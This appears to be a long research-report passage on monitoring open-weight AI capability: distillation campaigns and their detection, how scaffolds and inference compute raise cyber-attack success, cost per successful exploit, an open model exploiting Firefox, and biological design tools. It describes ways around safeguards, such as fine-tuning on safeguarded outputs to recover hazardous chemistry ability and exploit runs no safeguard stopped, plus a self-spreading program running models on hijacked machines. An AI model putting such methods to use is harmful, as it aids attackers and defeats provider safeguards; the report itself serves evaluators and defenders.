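Retesting a model is cheap. Ten runs of UK AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each, or $460 in total. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, would use at most 875 million tokens, or about $400 at the same price per token. Repeating both sets of tests on ten such models every quarter would cost around $35,000 a year, plus staff.

Worst-case tests are expensive because they require training. With the budget that OpenAI assumed, retraining a single model every quarter would cost at least $4 million a year. Even a modest attempt needs a lot of hardware. Just running Inkling at full precision takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, or about $1,350 a day at the price of Lu's. Thinking Machines has promised grants for safety research on its fine-tuning service, which could spare outside testers the cost of a cluster. The team must also guard the trained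 model closely, because a thief would get the derivative that the test was meant to warn about. OpenAI did not release the versions it trained.

A sensible compromise is to retest the strongest open models and their best derivatives every quarter, using current scaffolds. New training would be paid for when there is a specific reason, such as a much stronger base model, a published technique that clearly improves on older ones, or a derivative that outperforms its parent in a risky field.

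If a new public method appears at a random time, the first quarterly test to use it will come six or seven weeks later on average. The first annual test would come six months later on average, which is longer than the roughly four months open models have recently needed to match some closed models' hacking skills. Neither schedule would detect gains from private data or secret methods, except by luck.

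Most of the training budget should go to the strongest base models, since an adversary would probably start from one. But it is also worth retraining one old model, preferably gpt-oss, because OpenAI has published results for it. With the same base model and the same tests, any clear rise above those 2025 scores would have to come from better data, tools or training. A large rise would suggest that worst-case estimates for other models from the same period are also too low.

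## Detecting capability copied by distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but developers can also use it to copy abilities from a competitor's closed model without permission. The closed model's provider may detect the copying from the requests it receives, or tests of the resulting model may reveal it.

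### How copying raises a model's ability

The developer collects questions, gets answers from the stronger model (the teacher) and trains the weaker one (the student) to predict those answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns how to work through a problem. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 as the teacher, fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

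| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within ten points of R1 on both tests. The smallest scored less than nine points above chance on GPQA, so distillation can't transfer all of a strong teacher's capability to a very small model.

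The training took very little compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so training the largest student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24, about 5,000 times as much. The student already had its general knowledge from Alibaba's training, and DeepSeek had already done the trial and error that taught R1 to reason. A small developer's model can therefore improve sharply with little extra training compute, which is one reason legal thresholds based on compute can miss it.

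A teacher model can also write practice tasks, grade the student's attempts and clean up training data. These uses are harder to detect in the finished model, because a student that learns from grades may not pick up the teacher's wording.

### What the provider can see

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. Anthropic identified them by three signals, each of which can also mislead.

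Accounts that appear separate may be linked. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so linked accounts may have only a reseller in common.

Unusually heavy usage is easier to measure. American security agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much usage as a large company. A start-up whose product has just become popular could show the same pattern. A distiller can also avoid attention by spreading requests over several providers.

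Query volume is a particularly poor signal for detecting distillation by small groups. The Alpaca team needed only 52,000 examples. The largest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 52,000 every 25 minutes. A volume threshold set to detect a campaign of that size would miss a project the size of Alpaca.

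Repetitive prompts aimed at one skill are a more specific sign of distillation. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. But insurers processing claims and researchers running benchmarks also send thousands of nearly identical prompts. Requests to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer are better evidence, since few ordinary customers need this in bulk.

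Errors matter more if the provider acts on them without telling the customer. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. If the suspect is really an evaluator, this will produce a wrong benchmark score that nobody knows is wrong.

The provider may also never see a suspicious request. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' questions to Claude and saved the answers. Such traffic comes from ordinary use, so it is just as varied. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that providers may be able to stop direct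 campaigns fairly easily, but that purchased conversations remain elusive.

Filters that look for dangerous questions don't solve the problem either. In January 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* tested whether harmless-looking answers from a stronger, safeguarded model could make an open-weight model better at hazardous chemistry. Fine-tuning on those answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and the stronger model with its safeguards bypassed. For example, if the open-weight model had scored 20 and the stronger one 70, the fine-tuned model would have scored 40. The gain grew when the stronger model was more capable and when there was more training data, so the figure could be higher for current models.

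The researchers scored written instructions but did not test them in a laboratory. Their automatic judge agreed with human experts on 88% of the answer pairs the experts compared, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much the advice improved, and weaker evidence of whether someone could carry it out. Training on openly harmful answers was more effective, which suggests that the teacher's safeguards gave some protection. Anthropic, whose staff helped write the paper, has since reported that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

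### The disclosures of 2026

Other American companies made similar accusations in February. OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek employees had disguised how they accessed American models, according to Particle News' *Zhipu releases open-source GLM-5 as OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling US models*. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

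Anthropic's second disclosure, in September, covered seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
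| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The number of exchanges rose steeply, but better detection may account for some of the increase. The count is also a poor measure of copied ability because some exchanges served other purposes. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to its own customers, and Alibaba used Claude for engineering work as well as for training data.

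Outsiders can't check these counts, because the records are private. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. Its account is still fairly credible, because it includes specific methods and dates, and other companies saw some of the same groups on their own systems.

The American government supported the accusations on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' own records, so this is not clearly independent confirmation. The advisory also contains an error. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5,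 which OpenAI released more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

Replies from the accused companies are hard to find. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Martindale reports that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

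Providers can detect distillation before the copied model is finished. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

In a later case involving a dangerous skill, Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3's release it identified a Z.ai campaign aimed at the cyber abilities of leading American models. Z.ai's researchers made hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, had another American lab's best model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. They had tried Anthropic's Fable first but gave up on it because its safeguards spoiled the results. This fits Z.ai's explanation that GLM-5.3 improved by practising cyber tasks, since practice requires exercises and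 a way to grade them.

The public learned of the campaign in September, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic says it shares such findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so some defenders may have known earlier. A monitoring team should try to arrange in advance to receive them. Even with a private note naming only the developer and the skill it was trying to copy, evaluators would know which tests to prepare.

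### Traces in the finished model

Anyone can test a finished model for signs of copying, though usually only after its release. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs showed that fingerprints of the weights don't help detect copying by distillation.

Similar outputs are one sign that a model was trained on another's outputs. A method nicknamed "slop forensics" counts the words and phrases that each model overuses, then groups models with similar habits into a family tree. The results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because people have also suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another's habits without anyone intending it. Agreement on correct answers is even weaker evidence,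 since two good models should agree on them. Sharing many unusual mistakes is better evidence, especially if older models don't make them.

Some models also give the wrong name when asked who they are. The developer may have trained the model on another model's conversations without removing the name. The name can also come from web text, or from a scaffold with instructions that identify the model as Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek have forwarded requests to Claude, so a person who asks a Chinese service which model it runs may get a truthful answer from Claude. Testers should therefore question downloaded weights on their own machine, without a scaffold.

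A model sometimes identifies itself correctly. In February 2026, OpenRouter users tried to work out who had made an anonymous model called Pony Alpha, and their early guesses included Claude. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), the evidence then pointed to Z.ai, because the model called itself GLM in response to some prompts, its style matched, and Z.ai had announced a release for about that time. The self-identification was useful because the style and timing supported it.

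A distilled model may also score higher than its training compute would predict. But outsiders often have only a rough estimate of that compute, and contaminated benchmarks or good research can produce the same result. For example, an academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind showing what AlphaFold 2 could do. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80% on one measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. The team worked from a general description of AlphaFold 2's method and copied none of its outputs.

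### The allegation about GLM-5.2

Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the software company Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Graphistry had found that GLM-5.2's answers correlated unusually closely with those of the two American models, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. TheZvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, also thought it very likely that GLM-5.2 was heavily distilled from Claude, because it often called itself Claude and wrote like it. He said that GLM-5.2 used a Claude scaffold but doubted that the scaffold was the main cause of this behavior.

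The allegation remains unproven, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 made no finding about distillation. The September disclosures make the allegation more plausible. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. But that claim does not establish that Z.ai used those tokens to train GLM-5.2. Anthropic describes Z.ai collecting Opus 4.8's reasoning over ten days in June, and GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, so that campaign may have come too late to contribute much.

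Dated usage records could show which answers Z.ai had received before it finished training. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, Anthropic and OpenAI could then check whether it assigns unusually high probability to those exact answers, compared with equally good answers Z.ai never received. They would need to run the same check on models whose developers could not have had the answers. A clear difference that appeared only in GLM-5.2 would be strong evidence of copying. Z.ai could answer the allegation by letting an independent auditor inspect its training data. Graphistry's correlation would mean little if models released before Opus 4.8 matched it just as closely.

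Any copying that broke a company's terms of use was not necessarily a crime. Proof of copying also would not show how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from it. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without the copied data and compare the two versions.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

Nobody outside these companies can run that experiment, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI starts from the fact that in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to twofold.

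Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Judging by the Qwen models distilled from R1, it reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test, so the saving depends heavily on the skill. Across a broader set of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. The quantity of data available for distillation seems sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into the Qwen models.

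Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. A student model may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error by the student. The White House memo said that models distilled without authorisation don't match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this no longer consistently holds, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity ability. GLM-5.1 also beat its alleged teacher, Opus 4.6, on many public benchmarks, but Lebovic admits that this is consistent with the memo, which allowed for comparable scores on selected benchmarks. If GLM-5.1 really is better than Opus 4.6 at some cyber tasks, it must have learned something from other sources.

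Some analysts give distillation a smaller role. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the progress of Chinese labs is "really not a distillation story" and gives several other explanations, including China's data industry. This claim is hard to reconcile with a distillation campaign that targeted cyber skills just before GLM-5.3's release. But Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public, and GLM-5.3 still came close to it at building exploits. GLM-5.3 may have gained part of that skill from another lab's public model and part from Z.ai's own training.

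## What agent software and extra computing add

Fine-tuning and distillation change a model's weights, but a model can also become more capable with its weights unchanged if someone builds a better scaffold around it or uses more computation when running it. Neither produces new weights for monitors to find on a hosting site, and rules based on training compute don't count either one.

### How a fixed model gains ability

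A scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run a program. The scaffold runs the program, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step, repeating this until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. This lets the model run a first version of a program, read the error message and fix the mistake, instead of having to write a working program in one go. Scaffolds also manage memory, for instance by summarising the early part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read.

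Inference compute can pay for a longer attempt or for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can tell which one worked. That is usually easy in hacking, where the attacker can see whether they got in, and much harder in biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory. The 64% figure is also too high if the failures share a cause, such as a missing piece of knowledge.

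*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" and divides them into three classes. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools, better prompts, teams of agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow task. Asset gain comes from giving the model something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data on pathogens or a list of undisclosed software flaws.

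Public monitoring can track inference gain best, because performance often rises fairly regularly with computation. Systems gain is harder to forecast but tends to leave public evidence. Anyone can copy a good scaffold once its design is known. Asset gain is nearly invisible from outside, but it is limited to the few groups that hold the assets.

Goemans and colleagues argue that gains from agent software and extra computing let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level doesn't move. They accept that the base model may still set the limit, since many of the best-known demonstrations used frontier models or models close to them. One was Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Their argument is convincing for open-weight models, which start below the frontier. For example, a new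 way of using inference compute brought a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters up to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini.

### How large the gains are

Lyptus Research, a safety research organisation, found that a larger token budget greatly increased GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon on cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a set of 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the model's horizon rose from about 3 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. Horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

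Ten months is a rough figure. The researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the new successes may have come from a second try rather than the extra tokens. The longest tasks in the benchmarks listed in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* take an expert just under seven hours, so 10.5 hours is an extrapolation. The study is still strong evidence that 2 million tokens was too few to show what the model could do.

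An earlier measurement suggests that weak elicitation had been hiding a lot of capability. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reports finding in June 2025 that the best models had a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that pace, the horizon would have been under 20 minutes by early 2026, but the Lyptus study found three hours. Peters lists single-shot testing among the limitations of the earlier work. Better testing probably explains part of the jump, though the tasks also changed and models may have improved unusually fast.

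AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explained why an evaluator might keep a low token budget anyway. Using a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks lets AISI compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. On its simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens and thinks performance would keep improving with more.

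AISI also found that recent models benefit more than older ones from a large budget. Testing at a low fixed budget therefore understates the capabilities of new models the most, and the error grows over time. A monitoring team should record two results for each model, one at a fixed low budget to show the trend and one at a budget a serious attacker might pay for.

Extra computing helps less when a model lacks the underlying skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on breaking encryption methods, many of them deliberately weakened, with either two or sixteen hours per task. In the benchmark's harder tier, the model solved 119 tasks with two hours and 164 with sixteen. It solved 57 tasks only with sixteen hours and 12 only with two. The researchers attribute those 12 to chance, which suggests that some of the 57 were luck too. They conclude that the extra time let the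 model build and run its attacks but gave it no new codebreaking skill.

The effect of extra spending also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking exercises, and on a defensive exercise in which the model investigates records of past attacks. Increasing the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt raised the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the hacking exercises from 76.1% to 86.4%. Increasing it from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the model's score on the defensive exercise by less than a percentage point. Careful use of tools mattered more than long reasoning in the defensive exercise.

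There is less evidence about the effect of scaffolds alone, because testers often change the model at the same time. The Japanese AI Safety Institute changed only the scaffold between its two runs of GLM-5.3, but that change fixed a fault and added nothing new.

Another approach is to combine models. *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports that two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, tended to approach problems differently across ten practice break-ins. Taking the better result on each one brought the pair level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The pair had twice as many tokens, so the gain came partly from the extra computing. An attacker could do the same, since it is easy to see which model got in.

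Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, show the combined effect of new models and a new scaffold. In an earlier RAND study, people who had eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking exercises. The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The study can't separate the effect of the better models from that of the scaffold, but someone worried about novices cares about the combination, which arrived in less than a year.

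### GLM-5.3 and six versions of Firefox

In its October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI tested an open-weight model on software then in use. The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Mozilla puts fixes in Firefox's public source code before it ships them, so a skilled attacker can use a fix to work out the flaw in the version users still have.

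KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a setup in which GLM-5.3 received one version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release day. The model got one opening instruction and then worked without help for up to 48 hours. An attack counted as a success if merely opening a web page let the attacker steal a file from the visitor's computer. Ament and colleagues ran the tests offline and designed them to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

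GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same.

The six-out-of-six result is less general than it sounds, because the six were three main versions and a minor update to each, so they shared a lot of code. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but they had not established whether the method still worked on 159.0.

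The second flaw is also one of the more worrying parts of the result. Undisclosed flaws are among the restricted assets that Goemans and colleagues expect governments to hold, but KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3, a public model with simple tools, rediscovered this one by itself in every attempt.

A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November.

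The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, most of it spent on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for a first success, but probably far less than $100,000, because they wouldn't need to test six versions or document the results. If someone published a working scaffold, the next group's cost would fall towards $1,000.

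Anthropic had already reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. An attacker needs only one working exploit. If each fix had a 20% chance of yielding one, for example, ten unrelated fixes would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Anyone who knew about this result and the usual lag between closed and open models had good reason to run the same test on each strong open release. Epoch AI published its results about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, and attackers could have been doing the same work throughout that time.

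The most direct response is to shorten the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome have begun to do this by shipping weekly updates, but that may still be too slow, since GLM-5.3 finished within two days. KIberblick reports that the researchers worry most about router software and phone operating systems, where updates can take weeks or months to reach users.

### Cost per success

Epoch AI's result is useful for monitoring because it includes the cost per success, which is the money spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in ten, each success costs $500 on average.

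This number falls when the model improves, when the scaffold improves or when computation gets cheaper, so it captures changes that a test of the weights alone would miss. It can also keep falling after a benchmark has become so easy that its scores no longer distinguish between models. It is also close to what an attacker has to decide. Goemans and colleagues similarly describe developers asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because a model's absolute limit has become hard to establish.

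Published costs often leave out failed runs. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.2 that defeated a small, heavily protected program in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but four agents had been working in parallel, and Heelan puts the true cost nearer $150.

| Source | What counted as success | Model | Cost |
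| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Solving one Cybench exercise | GPT-5.5 | $1.16 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Solving one Cybench exercise | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.45 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Solving all the RAND exercises | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Under $20 in total |
| Heelan | Defeating one protected program | GPT-5.2 | About $150 with parallel runs |
| Ament and colleagues | Stealing a file through one Firefox version | GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 after preparation |
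| Ament and colleagues | Stealing a file through Chrome | GLM-5.3 | No success for about $100,000 |

The rows measure different tasks, so they don't form a trend. A trend requires the same task, repeated with newer models and scaffolds.

The average cost per solved exercise can understate the cost of solving hard ones. With the limit at $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved exercise. Raising the limit increased the average only to $1.45, but the additional solutions cost about $4.60 each. A dangerous task is more likely to resemble these harder exercises than the ones solved under the lower limit.

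Cost per success can also make a model look cheap when it refuses most attempts. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, $0.42, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and refusals cost very little. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all 117. Neither result shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, so a team should always report the success and refusal rates with the cost.

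If no attempt succeeds, a tester can still estimate a minimum cost per success, which is much more informative than reporting only the failure. After n failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 3/n. Suppose the whole Chrome budget had paid for 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each. The success rate would then probably be below 3%, and a success would cost more than about $33,000. The real minimum is lower if much of the money went on preparation, as it did with Firefox.

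To use this measure as a warning, a team could choose a few tasks that would matter in the real world, measure their cost every quarter and decide in advance at what cost to act. For example, if the cost of a particular attack fell from $16,000 to $8,000 in six months, it would reach $1,000 in another 18 months at the same pace. Defenders could plan around that date, although one strong new model could abruptly bring it forward. The team should record tokens as well as dollars, because a price cut makes an attack cheaper without making the model any better.

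Some attackers wouldn't pay for computing. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, who joined open-weight models to a harness to make a self-spreading program that ran its models on the machines it had taken over. The price of inference would do little to stop such a program, and it would also be a weak warning sign.

### Signals from public agent projects

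Goemans and colleagues advise developers to watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, Reddit, X and new research papers for ways to make models more capable. An outside monitoring team can do the same. Most of what it finds will be unimportant, since the great majority of agent systems don't meaningfully advance the frontier.

Public repositories are most informative when other people can reproduce the results in them. Heelan published the code and an explanation in January 2026, nine months before Epoch AI's Firefox result. This was an early sign that an individual with an agent could do difficult exploit work for the price of a dinner. It did not show that an open-weight model could attack Firefox, because the target was much smaller than a browser and the model was closed, but it was a good reason to start testing whether one could.

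A skill package is a reusable folder of instructions, scripts and examples that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A good one lets a novice install a specialist's working methods, and it may work with several models. A team can measure its effect by running the same model with and without the package on the same harmless exercises. If success rises clearly across several open-weight models, the package matters even if few people have downloaded it. If nothing changes, the package probably only repeats information the models already have.

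Leaderboard entries from unknown teams can reveal scaffolds that no frontier lab has tried. Live competitions give better evidence than old benchmarks because models can't have memorised the answers to new problems. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an open hacking contest in March 2025 in which two outside teams entered four AI agents. The best agent finished in the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that had registered, but in the top 21% of those that solved at least one problem. A monitoring team should check which teams are included in a ranking before reacting to it.

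An entry that combines an open-weight model with a public scaffold is the most urgent, because anyone can copy it the same day. If an entry uses a closed model, the provider can at least see the traffic. Either way, the monitoring team should ask for the logs, the token budget and the number of attempts, and then try to reproduce the score. The team should do the same when the cost of solving a task falls sharply, even if the top score hasn't changed.

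Removing an agent's tools is a quick way to test whether it has memorised the answers. Kassianik and colleagues did this with their defensive exercise, which uses a public dataset from 2017, and some models could still answer many of the questions without investigating anything. If an agent scores nearly as well without tools, its scaffold contributes little to the score.

Stars and downloads are weak evidence of ability, as Auto-GPT and OpenClaw both showed. Demonstrations mislead because the audience sees only the run that worked. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will probably produce a successful run to film within 20 tries. The maker may also have chosen an easy target or corrected the agent along the way. A demonstration is good evidence that something is possible, but whether it is a practical threat depends on the number of attempts, the total cost and the amount of human help.

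### Retesting old models with new scaffolds

When a promising scaffold appears, a team can measure what it adds by taking models whose abilities it already knows and running each with the old scaffold and the new one, on the same tasks and with the same number of tokens. New scaffolds often use more tokens, so without equal budgets, a gain from extra computation could be mistaken for a gain from the scaffold. Repeating the test with a larger budget shows how much extra computation adds.

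*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write programs to find flaws in code, is a good example to follow. It tested seven models with each of three harnesses, which shows whether a harness helps every model or only one. It also estimated results for time limits of 10 to 50 minutes by checking which answers were finished before each cutoff. Kassianik and colleagues did the same for spending limits. This method shows how results change with the limit from a single set of runs, but an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might work differently, so the estimates for short limits may be too low.

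Testing a new scaffold only on an old model can understate its effect, because a complex scaffold may help a stronger model more. Suppose a scaffold raises the score of last year's open model from 20% to 35% and this year's from 40% to 70%. A team that tested only the old model would expect a gain of 15 points on the new one, when the actual gain is 30. Testing the old model allows comparison over time, but assessing the present danger also requires testing the strongest current model.

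Testers also need to reset the practice systems after every run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target. In a comparison of scaffolds, leftover progress would make whichever one ran second look better.

If an old open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of capability with a public scaffold, people who already have the model can get the same result by installing the scaffold. Defenders then have no release date to prepare for, and they have only until attackers notice the scaffold to act.

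## Watching biological design tools

Scaffolds and extra computing mostly improve chatbots and the agents built on them, but biologists also use AI models called biological design tools, which work with the strings of letters that describe proteins and genomes. Researchers use them to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes, but some of these tools could also help a skilled person make a virus or toxin more dangerous. The model that proposed toxic molecules in 2021 was a similar tool for designing small chemicals.

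### How the tools differ from chatbots

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines what it does. To train a protein model, researchers hide some of the amino acids in known sequences and have the model predict them. After millions of examples, the model can estimate which mutations would damage a protein, and related models can propose new proteins. Genome models learn in a similar way from the four letters of DNA. One of the largest is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California.

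A small team can build a useful tool. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, give the example of Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures. Three graduate students at MIT built it in four months.

Most tests of chatbots' biological knowledge consist of written questions, for example about why an experiment failed. They can't be used on a protein model, which takes in a sequence and returns a number or another sequence. Such a model also has no trained refusals to get past. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BioRiskEval, a separate test for genome models. It measures how well a model predicts the sequences of human viruses, ranks the effects of mutations, and estimates how lethal different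 flu strains were in mice.

A high score means that a model has learned a lot about viruses, and vaccine designers need that knowledge too. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody has yet worked out how to convert such scores into a level of danger.

### What the surveys found

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that ranks leading tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results. The index rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a virus evade immunity. Eight of the 13 were fully open source.

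Epoch AI has catalogued many more tools in less depth. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes its early 2025 inventory of over 360 models. The 2026 successor, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, lists 1,196 released since September 2024. Universities produced the vast majority, although Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies build for their own use.

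About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, and 23% have open weights. Only 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. About 3.2% have safeguards, or 1.4% excluding frontier chatbots, nearly all of which have them.

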